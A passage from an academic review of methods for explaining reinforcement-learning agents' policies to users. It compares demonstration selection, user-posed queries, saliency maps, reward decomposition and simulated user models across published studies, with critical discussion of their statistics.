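The filter also adapts only to what learners believe about the reward, and assumes they all reason as in the IRL model. If an imitator predicted a detour on the third map, the filter would wrongly infer that this person thinks mud is very bad. Seeing the correct route would still help them, so corrections can be useful even when the filter misdiagnoses the mistake.

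### Choosing the most surprising actions

Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein propose another way to choose demonstrations from a user's current beliefs, in a paper included in *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). Their program estimates these beliefs with Bayesian IRL, which produces a sample of rewards that the user might infer from the demonstrations so far. It then scores each action a in a state s by

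P(a | s, R*) / average of P(a | s, R̃ᵢ),

where R* is the agent's real reward, R̃ᵢ are the sampled ones, and P is how likely an approximately rational agent with that reward would be to take the action. Suppose the delivery robot drives through mud with a probability of 0.9, but the sampled rewards imply 0.2 on average. The score is 4.5. If the user already expects it with a probability of 0.9, the score is only 1.

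Single actions that score highly may not form a possible route, so the program plans ahead and looks for the sequence with the highest discounted total score. Unlike Huang and colleagues' method, it doesn't need a short list of candidate rewards that includes the right one. But the formula as it stands can favour untypical behaviour. For example, an action scores 10 if the agent would take it with a probability of 0.1 and the user expects it with a probability of 0.01.

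Choudhury and colleagues report that their demonstrations made the inferred rewards more accurate in a grid world with three goals. They have not yet tested the method on people or compared it with other machine teaching methods. The method also simulates the user's beliefs, so two users who saw the same demonstrations would get the same next one, even if only one had understood. To adapt to each user, the method would need something like Lee and colleagues' tests.

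### Letting the user ask

Users can also point out gaps in their understanding by asking questions. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that answers questions about a robot's policy, such as when it will take a certain action. The system looks for a logical expression that covers most of the states in which the robot takes that action, and translates it into text. If a user asks the delivery robot when it drives through mud, it might answer, "When going round takes more than three extra actions." This would answer the question that two demonstrations had left open. But the system can give this answer only if somebody has defined "extra actions" as a concept it can use.

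Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, answer questions with clips instead. Their users specify how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. For example, someone might ask to see a self-driving car start in the top lane of a motorway behind another car, and stay behind a car until it reaches the bottom lane. The system translates this into a formula of temporal logic, which describes how things change over time:

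(start ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U end).

The symbol ∧ means "and", X means "from the next frame" and U means "until". The system reads through recordings of the agent until it finds the end of a matching clip, then reads backwards to find its start. It needs no access to the agent's network or rewards.

In pilot studies, Amitai and colleagues let people write their questions freely, but many, such as "The Frog can hop away from vehicles," were too vague for a program. The final version uses drop-down menus, which still allow 30,000 queries about the motorway. They tested it with 40 people without expert knowledge, who matched queries to clips or descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% chose the right answer from four options. Nearly all the mistakes came from confusing positions, such as "behind" and "in front of", or from misunderstanding the conditions on what happens during a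 clip.

In a second study, 13 graduate students looked for a fault that Amitai and colleagues had planted in a driving agent. One agent drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, then tried to crash from that point on. Eight students used ASQ-IT, and the other five could browse 40 clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. One ASQ-IT user, studying a different agent, worked through a list of possible triggers. The student saw nothing suspicious in eight clips of the first trigger. In all 12 clips of a later trigger, the agent then made the same lane change, which convinced the student that this trigger was the right one. Amitai and colleagues report that the ASQ-IT group performed better and was more engaged. The comparison is tentative with so few participants, but developers looking for a fault need to test their own hypotheses, as this student did.

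### Mixing both kinds of examples

In *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, Qian and Unhelkar (2022) let users combine examples chosen by a program with their own. Users could set up a situation, for instance by moving a rescue robot or removing a fire from its map, and ask what the robot would do. The 24 participants each learned about three robots, with 25 examples per robot. For one robot the program chose all the examples, for another the participant did, and for the third the participant could mix the two.

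On average, people predicted a robot's actions better with the mixture than with the program's examples alone. The largest difference was for a recycling robot, at 90% against 68%, but only eight people used each method with that robot. Across all the robots, the method had no significant effect on how well people predicted actions (p = 0.17) or understood the robots' objectives (p = 0.22), but it did affect how they rated the learning experience (p = 0.049). The comparison also changed the source of the program's examples, which came from Qian and Unhelkar's own algorithm in the mixture and from Huang and colleagues' method when used alone.

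People who chose all their examples themselves did about as well as those with the mixture. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that users may be better than the program's user model at identifying what they don't know. Still, three quarters of the participants said they would like both kinds of examples and would rather choose the proportions themselves.

### Questions about a team of robots

A team of robots is harder to explain than a single robot because each may see only what is nearby and act without knowing what the others are doing. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises a team's behaviour in a diagram of tasks, with arrows for the order in which the robots complete them. Suppose one robot puts out a fire and then helps to lift a beam, a second treats a victim and then helps with the same beam, and a third clears a path.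 The program goes through each robot's list of tasks, merges the shared task into one point and removes redundant arrows. The diagram then shows that the fire and the victim come before the beam, but doesn't specify when the third robot clears the path.

The program uses such diagrams from many runs to answer questions about when robots do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do afterwards. If someone asks when the two robots lift the beam, it might reply that they must first put out the fire and treat the victim, and that somebody *may* also need to clear the path. Hayes and Shah designed their method for one robot, so its answers don't include this "may".

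Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries and the answers separately. In the first study, 20 people used both the new summaries and a separate graph for each robot to answer questions such as which robots could complete a task. They got significantly more questions right with the new summaries (4.25 out of 6) than with the separate graphs (3.1). However, they rated the new summaries significantly higher only for completeness.

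In the second study, 21 people read answers to questions and then predicted what the robots would do. For all three kinds of questions, they made significantly more correct predictions with the new answers than with answers from a version of Hayes and Shah's method applied to each robot separately. They also rated the new answers higher on all seven scales, including trust and satisfaction. These are strong results for so small a study, and they show that participants could use good answers. But Boggess and colleagues chose the questions, so the study did not test whether participants would have known what to ask.

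### The effort of asking, and knowing what to ask

Taking tests and asking questions requires more time and effort from users than watching a few clips. Amitai and colleagues' participants needed about ten minutes of training before they could use the menus, and they gave the system neutral ratings for efficiency. Many found it confusing at first but easier with practice. An engineer looking for a fault, or a clinician deciding whether to rely on a treatment policy, may well accept the extra effort. A passenger probably won't go through 22 demonstrations and tests before a taxi ride, and a driver with two seconds to take over has no time to ask questions.

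A harder problem is that users may not realise what they don't understand. Qian and Unhelkar raise this objection, although their participants did well when choosing their own examples. Those participants could see the robot's whole world, such as a grid with five landmarks, and had only a few things to vary. But no one would think to ask how a few pixels at the top of the screen affect an Atari agent. A program that picks the tests can cover situations the user would not think of, but only if its designer has included the relevant features.

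The same is true of the menus from which users choose their questions. In the debugging study, students could find the fault because the menus included lanes and the positions of other cars. Several people in the first study wanted to ask about the car's speed and its distance from other cars, but the menus did not include these. If a car brakes too late only at high speed, a user of those menus could find the fault only by happening to notice it in a clip.

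## Do users learn more from well-chosen situations or from reasons for single actions?

A program or the user can choose the situations, but in either case the designer has to decide whether to explain the agent's action in each one. Reading an explanation takes time that the user could spend watching the agent in another situation. Supporters of local explanations expect users to apply the reasons for one action to new situations, while supporters of policy summaries expect users to learn more from seeing what the agent does when a lot is at stake.

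Researchers can compare the effects of choosing situations well and giving reasons by varying both in the same experiment. Some participants see ordinary situations and others see important ones, and half of each group also gets reasons for the agent's actions. No group can get only reasons, because each reason explains an action in a particular situation, and someone has to choose that situation. The closest alternative is to give reasons for actions in randomly chosen situations.

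### Explaining the same 14 decisions in different ways

In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) report an experiment that varied only the reasons. They tested 124 students who had never taken a course on AI. (The shorter *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* describes the same experiment.) They built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank surrounded by four areas and must attack something in one of them. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged.

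All participants saw the same 14 decisions, which made up four complete games. For each decision, they predicted what the agent would attack and then saw what it did. One group got no explanation, one got saliency maps, one got bars showing the reward decomposition for each possible action, and one got both. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Anderson and colleagues marked these descriptions, giving a quarter of the marks for each of four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score and that it prefers attacking enemies to attacking allies.

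People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the groups were pooled, people who had seen reward bars also wrote better descriptions than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The same difference for saliency maps was not quite significant (p = 0.086).

The reward bars also revealed a flaw that participants could hardly have noticed by watching. The agent never seemed to attack an ally unless it had no other option, but it often predicted large penalties for harming allies even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had sometimes attacked allies at random, and its Q-values still reflected this. Only eight people noticed the problem, and all of them had seen reward bars. Saliency maps seem to have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 people who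 mentioned this, ten had seen the maps.

Participants did not get better at predicting the agent's actions over the 14 decisions, whichever explanations they saw. They made each prediction before seeing the explanation for that decision, so they could benefit only by applying earlier explanations to a new situation. Reward bars seem to have helped at the three decisions where an enemy tank was present, because they showed that the agent prioritised other targets. But at three other decisions, participants who saw both kinds of explanation predicted worst, and those who saw none predicted best.

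Both kinds of explanation together may have been too much to take in. The screen showed 24 reward bars, each with five saliency maps. People in this group needed more extra time than the reward group and the saliency group combined, and they ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for all the other groups together. But they could look at up to four rows of saliency maps, while the saliency group had only one, so the experiment doesn't show exactly what happens when the same two explanations are combined.

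Explanations can also draw attention away from the situation. Many people who had seen reward bars predicted the next action by imagining the next set of bars. Those who saw only reward bars referred to the current state of the game significantly less often than the other groups. Anderson and colleagues found no clear evidence that imagining the bars helped people predict correctly.

This is good evidence that reasons for single actions can improve people's descriptions of an agent, and weak evidence that they improve predictions. We can't tell from it whether a different set of situations would have helped more, because everyone saw the same ones.

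### When important situations mattered more

Huber and colleagues varied both the situations and the reasons in a study with 133 participants and three Pacman agents. One agent had the game's ordinary rewards, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received a large extra penalty for getting caught by a ghost. Participants watched five clips of each agent. For half of the participants, the clips were chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which selects important and varied states. The others saw clips picked at random from the agent's play, which mostly show situations the agent is likely to meet. Half of each group saw the clips with green saliency maps overlaid.

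Participants first chose up to three objects that they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, such as power pills or blue ghosts. They gained points for relevant objects and lost points for irrelevant ones. Then they compared the agents in pairs and picked the one they would rather have play for them. These are the average results:

| What participants saw | Score for identifying strategies | Correct comparisons out of 3 |
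|---|---|---|
| Likely states | 1.5 | 1.63 |
| Likely states with saliency maps | 0.73 | 1.95 |
| Important states | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Important states with saliency maps | 2.55 | 2.13 |

Without saliency maps, showing important states led to significantly better results than showing likely states, both for identifying strategies (p = 0.008) and for comparing agents (p = 0.014). With saliency maps, the advantage of important states was larger for identifying strategies (p = 0.00003) but not significant for comparing agents (p = 0.18).

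Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve how well people identified strategies or compared agents. The most promising difference was among people who saw likely states, who compared agents somewhat better with the maps (p = 0.062). But they scored only half as well at identifying strategies when they had the maps. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps helped, so they did not report whether this drop was significant. People who saw important states without maps did much better at identifying strategies than people who saw likely states with maps (2.5 against 0.73), and slightly better at comparing agents.

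The scoring did not obviously disadvantage saliency maps. Participants got a point for naming Pacman itself, because all three agents relied mostly on the area around it, which the maps highlighted. In their written descriptions, people who had seen the maps were more likely to mention this area, while people who had seen important states were more likely to identify an agent's goal. Among those who saw important states, the maps raised the average score for written descriptions from 1.50 to 2.13, though this difference was again not quite significant (p = 0.088). The maps may therefore have added some information that the clips lacked, but not the information participants most needed.

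Experience with AI may affect how useful saliency maps are. Huber and colleagues looked separately at 17 participants who had taken a course on AI or did research on it. Those who saw important states with saliency maps got an average of 2.5 of the three comparisons right, while those who saw important states without maps got 1.6. These groups had only four and five people, so one more correct answer would have raised the first average by 0.25. The researchers had not planned to compare these groups and did not test the difference for significance.

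Experience with training agents may help people interpret saliency maps, though. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good if its attention was spread over many parts of the screen, because it seemed to be considering more information. In fact, the agent hadn't yet learned what was important. Someone who has trained agents is less likely to make this mistake, so saliency maps may be more useful to developers than to other users.

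### When reasons mattered more

Septon and colleagues used almost the same design but replaced saliency maps with reward decomposition. They ran one study with four agents driving on a motorway and another with three Pacman agents. The first study had 127 participants and the second had 159, after excluding people who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. For each pair of rewards, such as those for driving fast and for keeping to the right-hand lane, participants said which one the agent preferred or that it had no preference.

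Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both studies, whether they saw likely or important states (p = 0.014 and 0.018 for driving, p < 0.001 for Pacman). People who saw likely states with reward bars also did significantly better than people who saw important states without them (p = 0.017 for driving, p < 0.001 for Pacman). The same comparison in the saliency study gave the opposite result.

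Without reward bars, choosing important states helped only in Pacman (p = 0.002). Septon and colleagues suggest that the motorway allows too few different behaviours for the choice of states to matter. With reward bars, the choice of states made no significant difference overall in either study.

The choice may still matter when an agent's preferences are nearly equal. One driving agent received a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. One Pacman agent valued blue ghosts only slightly more than normal pills. These shares of participants identified the preferences correctly:

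| What participants saw | Driving agent | Pacman agent |
|---|---|---|
| Likely states | 18% | 12% |
| Important states | 26% | 30% |
| Likely states with reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| Important states with reward bars | 55% | 31% |

The reward bars seem to have helped a lot with the driving agent, and the important states a little. The important states seem to have helped more with the Pacman agent, where adding reward bars to them made almost no difference. Septon and colleagues take these figures as a sign that combining the two can help in difficult cases.

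This is weak evidence. The 95% confidence intervals for the driving agent overlap a great deal, running from 41% to 69% for important states with reward bars and from 34% to 54% for likely states with reward bars. There were also only three possible answers, so random guessing would be right a third of the time, and none of the groups did better than that on the Pacman agent. Showing people important states may have kept them from being misled without teaching them what the agent preferred.

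### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the explanations themselves. Unlike saliency maps, reward bars can distinguish chasing a ghost from fleeing it. Huber and colleagues also found that their saliency maps depended on what the network had learned but hardly differed between actions, so the maps couldn't explain why Pacman turned left instead of right.

Saliency maps have been of limited help even for classifiers, where users don't have to think about future states. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a program would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could see how the program had classified 12 similar ones. People who also saw saliency maps for these examples predicted 60.7%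 of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045).

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the program relied on, 84% of the features named by those with maps were ones a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% for those without maps. But knowing that legs mattered in one photograph doesn't tell you how much they will matter in another, or what happens if they are hidden. Participants in all groups were right less than half the time about photographs the program got wrong. Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend combining saliency maps with global explanations and studying which examples to show people. With an agent, users must also work out how the highlighted object affects its plans, which may explain why the maps helped even less in Pacman.

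The two Pacman studies also presented their explanations differently. Huber and colleagues put the saliency maps on moving video, and one participant complained that the green areas were hard to see. Fewer than a third of the reasons participants gave for their answers about strategies mentioned the highlighting. Septon and colleagues wanted to avoid this problem, so they showed reward bars next to still images. Participants without reward bars watched clips, so only they saw the moments before and after each decision. People did better with the bars even though they saw less of the agent's behaviour, but part of the benefit may have come from being able to study a still image.

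The most important difference is probably what the researchers asked. Reward bars show almost directly which reward an agent prefers, so a participant asked about that preference could often answer by finding the tallest bar. In Pacman, the bars even show the Q-values that helped the researchers work out the correct answers. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well. A participant who reads the bars correctly might still be unable to predict what the agent will do when two ghosts approach.

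Participants in the saliency study had to judge which agent plays better, which people can do by watching how each one copes with dangerous moments. A saliency map doesn't show how well an agent plays. The strategy game fits the same pattern, in which explanations help people with questions about what they show. Saying that the agent maximises its score earned a quarter of the marks for describing it, and reward bars show this clearly. Of the 46 people who mentioned it, 36 had seen the bars. None of the explanations directly displayed the agent's next action, and none consistently helped people predict it.

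Reasons can still improve predictions, as Madumal and colleagues' causal explanations did in StarCraft II, so we can't conclude from these studies that either situations or reasons are better in general. A developer who wants to check an agent's priorities should probably look at its reward decomposition, if it has one. Someone choosing between two agents will probably learn more from seeing them in important situations, especially if the alternative is a saliency map.

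### What later studies add

Later studies suggest that the right kind of reason can help users even when the situations are well chosen. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selected the states, and a program then altered each image so that the agent would choose a different action. For example, if removing a ghost from the picture makes Pacman turn right instead of left, the ghost was probably a reason for turning left. People who saw these altered images identified the strategies of Pacman agents better than people who saw only the original states. Unlike reward bars, such images can be made for an agent that is already trained.

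*RACCER* (2023) compared these images with a method that constructs alternative situations by considering whether the agent could reach them. Participants who had studied ten states with the new explanations predicted 76% of an agent's actions correctly, more than with the earlier method. Before the study, the researchers had to modify HIGHLIGHTS-DIV because it mostly selected similar states, so even a comparison of two local explanations depended on finding a suitable set of situations.

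*xSRL* (2024) compared local and global explanations more directly, and also tested a combination of the two. Its 270 participants answered questions about safe and unsafe agents that had to navigate to a goal. With local explanations, they answered 48% of the questions about unsafe agents correctly, compared with 60% with global explanations. For safe agents, the figures were 69% and 74%. These results seem to favour global explanations. However, the local explanations were for states the researchers had chosen because the agent estimated the highest risk there. The local group therefore had both reasons and carefully selected situations, and we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

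Most other studies do not vary the situations. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) tested whether people could spot a flawed agent with and without explanations, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a trial with 70 people, about half of whom got explanations of an agent's mistakes. Such designs can test whether giving a reason helps. Huber and colleagues point out that researchers who test local explanations still choose which states to explain, usually without treating this choice as part of the experiment, and that it may strongly affect what people learn.

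### How to separate the two effects

A better experiment would show every participant clips in the same format, each pausing at one decision. The clips would show either likely or important states. During the pause, participants would see a saliency map, reward bars or nothing extra, which makes six groups. Participants who got an explanation would still see the lead-up to each decision, and those given a saliency map could read it while the picture was still.

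The questions should be ones that none of the explanations directly answers. Participants could predict what the agent will do in new states, including everyday and high-stakes ones, since a summary of dangerous moments might teach people little about the rest of the game. The researchers should take the correct answers from recordings of the agent's behaviour instead of its Q-values. They should also repeat the experiment with several sets of clips, in case one set is unusually revealing.

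The comparison should also control for time. If the reward bars take an extra minute to read, another group should spend that minute watching more clips. Suppose people predict 70% of the actions correctly with the reward bars and 60% with the same clips alone. If people who watch extra clips instead of reading the bars also reach 70%, the designer could get the same benefit without explaining any decision.

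## How do people infer a policy from examples, and does matching their reasoning help?

Supporters of user models expect people to predict an agent's actions better when a program selects examples to suit how they reason. Lage and colleagues tested this on simulated users and then on real ones, and the simulations supported it much more strongly.

### Simulated users

Lage and colleagues selected some summaries for users who infer the agent's rewards (IRL) and others for users who compare new states with the examples (IL). Simulated users of both kinds then predicted the agent's actions in the remaining states from each summary, a task known as policy reconstruction.

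There were three agents. One moved around a grid of 81 tiles, where each tile's colour was worth between −100 and 100. Another played Pacman on a tiny board with one food pellet and one ghost. The last treated simulated HIV patients, giving them one, both or neither of two drugs based on six biomarkers. The summaries showed 12 states for Pacman and 24 for each of the other two agents.

The simulated users usually predicted far better with the summary selected for their own way of reasoning. In the gridworld, with the two summaries that Lage and colleagues later showed to people, the IRL reasoner predicted 91% of the unseen actions correctly with the IRL summary but only 20% with the IL summary, no better than guessing among the five possible actions. The IL reasoner got 63% with the IL summary and 24% with the IRL summary.

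In two cases, a mismatch between the summary and the reasoning did little harm. In Pacman, the IRL reasoner did about as well with an IL summary as with an IRL one. In the HIV simulator, an IL reasoner given an IRL summary of four-step sequences predicted few actions correctly, but its predicted policy would have earned nearly the same reward as the agent's own.

A summary should suit the simulated user for whom a program selected it, so we can't infer from these results whether real people reason like either model. But wrong assumptions about how users reason can make a summary less useful. How much less may depend on the summary. Huang and colleagues also tested their driving examples on several simulated observers, and the examples selected for observers who compare the positions of two routes worked fairly well for the others too. A designer who doesn't know how users reason could look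 for a summary that works under several user models.

### Real users

Lage and colleagues then recruited 147 people online. Each saw one summary, either for the HIV agent or for the gridworld agent, and predicted nine further actions. The researchers left out Pacman because people would already have had expectations about the game, and they disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the biomarkers. They expected more imitation in the HIV task because it is hard to work out how the drugs change the biomarkers.

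These are the average shares of correct predictions, along with how the simulated users did on the same nine questions:

| Task and summary | Simulated imitator | Simulated IRL reasoner | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, IL summary | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV, IRL summary | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Gridworld, IL summary | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Gridworld, IRL summary | 11% | 100% | 37% |

Participants also described how they made their predictions. In the HIV task, 78% described some form of imitation, typically looking for the patient in the summary whose blood tests were most similar. Only one person described inferring what the agent was trying to achieve. People in this task did significantly better with the IL summary than with the IRL summary (p < 0.001), as expected from the user-model argument.

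In the gridworld, the type of summary made no significant difference. People also reasoned in more varied ways there. About 27% described inferring the agent's goal, usually that it took the shortest path to a blue tile and stopped there, and 15% described imitation. The rest were too vague to classify.

This mixture could explain why the averages were so similar. According to the simulations, a group with equal numbers of imitators and IRL reasoners would get 50% right with one summary and 56% with the other, even if every person benefited greatly from a matching summary. But if that were the explanation, the people who described inferring goals should have done far better with the IRL summary, and they didn't. Perhaps they needed less evidence than the simulated reasoner. Participants could see the whole grid, and an agent stopping on a blue tile strongly suggests its goal.

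The people who described inferring goals predicted 66% of the actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. This doesn't establish that inferring goals made them more accurate. Someone who has spotted the pattern will predict well and find the pattern easy to describe, while someone who hasn't may only be able to copy nearby arrows.

### How far to trust the HIV result

The HIV task provides the best evidence that matching a summary to people's reasoning helps them, but the two summaries differed in more than the user model. The IL summary showed 12 separate states, while the IRL summary showed four sequences of three states. If a patient's biomarkers change little from one step to the next, the sequences gave imitators fewer distinct cases to copy. So part of the advantage may have come from variety, which HIGHLIGHTS-DIV provides without simulating how users reason.

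The study also used only one summary of each type for each task. If the IRL summary for the HIV agent happened to be unusually confusing, every participant who saw it would have been affected, and recruiting more people would not have revealed the problem.

The choice of questions probably made the effect look larger. Lage and colleagues picked nine states where the simulations predicted a clear benefit from matching. On those states, the simulated imitator got 67% right with the IL summary and 33% with the IRL summary, compared with 89% and 76% on all the unseen states. A mismatched summary might therefore reduce a person's accuracy much less on questions about typical patients.

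People also did worse than the simulated users with matching summaries, partly because they paid attention to different features. In the HIV task, some participants compared the heights of the biomarker bars, and others compared the overall shape of the graph. In the gridworld, some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only the colours mattered to it. So a designer who correctly assumes that users imitate may still pick unhelpful examples, because users may not see the same situations as similar as the designer does.

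The summary may also affect how people reason. Lage and colleagues published all the gridworld answers with their classifications. Ten of the 14 answers they classed as imitation came from people who had seen the IL summary, and 12 of the 20 they classed as inferring goals came from people who had seen the IRL summary. These numbers are too small to establish an effect, but sequences of arrows leading to a blue tile might well prompt people to think about goals. If so, a designer who chose a summary to match users' reasoning would also be influencing that reasoning.

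The study's main limitation is that no participants saw random examples or a HIGHLIGHTS summary. It compares one user model with another, so we can't tell from it whether using either model is better than using none.

### Showing only one of two strategies

Huang and colleagues did make that comparison. Their participants saw examples of a self-driving car's behaviour and predicted which of four routes it would take in each of six new traffic situations. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and this rating counted against them if their prediction was wrong.

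The best examples were selected for an observer who rules out a hypothesis about the car's rewards if the route it implies is too far from the one shown. People who saw these examples scored significantly higher than people who saw the example selected for an exact observer (p = 0.025). However, Huang and colleagues tried five approximate observers and made this comparison only for the most successful one. The difference would not be significant under the simplest correction for five attempts, which requires p < 0.01.

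They then showed eight random examples to another group. To avoid a lucky or unlucky selection, they generated 1,000 random sequences and used one of average informativeness. People who saw the best approximate observer's examples scored higher than those who saw the random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The exact observer's single example seemed to do worse than the random ones. Having only one example probably doesn't fully explain this, because the number of examples had almost no correlation with people's scores across all the groups (r = 0.03).

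In each informative type of traffic situation, the car could follow one of two strategies. For example, it could merge in front of another car or behind it, and it could overtake a slow car or stay behind it. People did well on strategies they had seen. But those who had seen the car merge only in front did worse when it merged behind than people who had seen no merging at all, apparently because they had concluded that the car always merged in front.

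To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted the helpful examples for each strategy. If a summary contains two clips of merging in front and none of merging behind, the count is 2 for merging in front and −2 for merging behind. If it contains no merging, both counts are 0. The counts correlated strongly with people's scores (r = 0.83). This correlation may be overstated, since the researchers devised the measure after noticing the pattern in the same data.

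These mistakes are hard to explain if people reason as in the IRL model. Someone who has inferred how the car weighs speed against safety would realise that it may merge in front when the gap is large and behind when it isn't. An imitator could easily miss this. The mistakes would also fit Huang and colleagues' idea that people think of a general strategy first. Alternatively, people may simply have assumed that the examples were typical.

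Passengers can be worse off after watching accurate clips of the car than after watching none. Someone who has only seen it merge in front might not be ready when it brakes sharply to merge behind.

### Does the user model add anything to coverage?

Huang and colleagues changed their program to cover more strategies. Once no further example would teach the simulated observer much, the program added examples of strategies it had not yet shown. Another group saw eight random examples, one for each strategy. These are the comparisons with the ordinary random examples:

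| How the program chose the examples | Difference from random examples |
|---|---|
| Approximate observer | p = 0.23 |
| Random, but covering all strategies | p = 0.159 |
| Approximate observer, with coverage | p = 0.049 |

Only the combination did significantly better than random examples, so Huang and colleagues concluded that both the user model and coverage are useful. They acknowledge that they did not correct for testing several hypotheses. Even with only two comparisons, the simplest correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.025, and a p-value of 0.049 would no longer be significant.

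Measuring what the user model adds requires comparing the two groups that had coverage, but Huang and colleagues don't report a direct test between them. One of these groups did significantly better than the random group (p = 0.049) and the other didn't (p = 0.159), but the two may not have differed significantly from each other.

Coverage is easier to provide than a full user model. A designer needs a list of the agent's main strategies and a clip of each, but doesn't have to know how users calculate rewards or which features they notice. Coverage still relies on the assumption that users will overgeneralise from whichever strategy they see. The study supports this assumption more than it supports the detailed calculations of any of the simulated observers.

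### Learners who explain their reasoning

Narayan collected much more detailed descriptions of how people reason. The 39 participants learned about the delivery robot and the skateboard agent from the same demonstrations and tests, and saw the correct route whenever they got a test wrong. One group only predicted the routes, and another also explained each prediction. The third first saw an incorrect route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the correct one. Teachers have successfully used incorrect examples like these in mathematics lessons.

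The incorrect routes came from mistakes that learners commonly made in Lee and colleagues' study of teaching with tests. For instance, many learners underestimated the penalty for crossing mud and sent the robot through it when a short detour would have been better.

Narayan expected the group with erroneous examples to choose optimal routes more often, have less regret, and improve most on both measures between a same-day test and one a day or so later. Narayan also expected this group to feel it had learned the most and to find the learning most taxing. The results supported none of these six hypotheses. In the later test, both groups that wrote explanations chose optimal routes slightly more often and the control group slightly less often, but the differences were not significant. Only 30 people returned for that test, including eight from the group that explained their predictions. Narayan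 estimates that a similar study would need 20 to 40 people per group, so these results can't rule out a useful effect.

The explanations themselves are more informative. Two coders classified 363 of them, agreeing on 78% of those they both read. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about the costs and benefits of features, which Narayan counted as IRL. One participant described "testing my theory of green's value" (the robot's recharging stations were green). Two people mostly imitated earlier demonstrations, four mainly restated the task, three mainly wrote about how confident or confused they were, and one fitted none of these categories. The IRL reasoners generally predicted the agents' routes better than the others.

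Narayan takes this as support for the assumption that people learn robot policies by IRL. The result is good evidence that many people can reason this way, but the study's design made them likely to do so. The lessons taught a series of trade-offs, such as crossing mud versus taking extra actions, and asking people to explain a prediction may encourage them to look for reasons. The coding also favoured IRL because it counted references to features and their penalties. Someone imitating earlier demonstrations, who expects the robot to avoid mud whenever the detour is about as short as one it took before, might have mentioned the same features and penalties.

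### What psychologists have found

Psychologists have good evidence that people infer goals from actions. The model in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) assumed that agents pursue their goals rationally within the limits of their surroundings. It inferred an agent's goal from its actions in a simple simulated world, then predicted what the agent would do when the surroundings changed. Its predictions closely matched those of adults, and it also accounted for several inferences that infants make before they can talk. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), by the same researchers, developed the approach further. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, later models of this kind have closely matched how people infer preferences, beliefs and costs from behaviour.

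The research behind the imitation model is less direct because neither study examined how people predict someone else's actions. Medin and Schaffer studied how people classify objects, and Daw and colleagues studied how people choose their own actions.

Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019), in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, tested both kinds of reasoning in one task. Participants watched another player choose between slot machines and sometimes chose for themselves. Each machine showed the odds of receiving a red, green or blue token. Only one colour was valuable at a time, and only the other player knew which. Participants could imitate the player's recent choices, or infer the valuable colour and pick the machine most likely to produce it. One machine was unavailable in each round, so the two approaches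 often led to different choices.

Participants both copied the other player's actions and inferred that player's goal. The other player's past actions and the inferred colour each helped to predict participants' choices, in an initial group of 30 and in a second group of 30. The most accurate model combined the two approaches and gave more weight to inferring goals when that inference was more reliable.

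*No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies* (Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, 2025) reports a similar experiment, in which 226 people chose between fishing boats. It included sequences designed to distinguish imitators from people who infer goals. For example, suppose a mentor who knows which fish is valuable picks boat A, which has a 20% chance of catching it, over a boat with no chance. The mentor then picks boat B, which has an 80% chance, over another boat with no chance, and finally picks A again. Participants then choose between A and B. An imitator picks A, the mentor's latest and most frequent choice, while someone who has worked out which fish is valuable picks B.

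On average, participants made the goal-based choice 62% of the time. The model that best fit all their choices combined inferring goals, with a weight of about 0.64, and copying the mentor's last action. Raising the reward tenfold did not change how they reasoned. If this also holds outside the laboratory, we shouldn't expect users to think harder about an agent's goals just because a decision is important, although the bonuses never exceeded $3.50.

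In both experiments, participants chose for themselves instead of predicting another agent's actions, so the results may not carry over fully to policy summaries. But the researchers inferred people's reasoning from their choices, which is more reliable than classifying vague descriptions. The results also suggest that a user model shouldn't have to treat each person as either an imitator or an IRL reasoner. On the earlier map, an IRL reasoner expects the delivery robot to drive through mud and an imitator expects it to go round. A user with Levy and colleagues' weights would assign a probability of 0.64 to the robot driving through. A program could select examples for such a user just as it does for the simpler user models.

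### Why people imitated in one task and inferred goals in another

Lage and colleagues suggest that familiarity may matter, since people tended to imitate in the less familiar HIV task. They did not test this, and the two tasks differed in many other ways. The gridworld participants saw a map on which they could trace the agent's path to a goal. The HIV participants saw bar graphs of disguised biomarkers, which made the agent's goal difficult to infer. One of them wrote that it wasn't clear whether each bar was good or bad.

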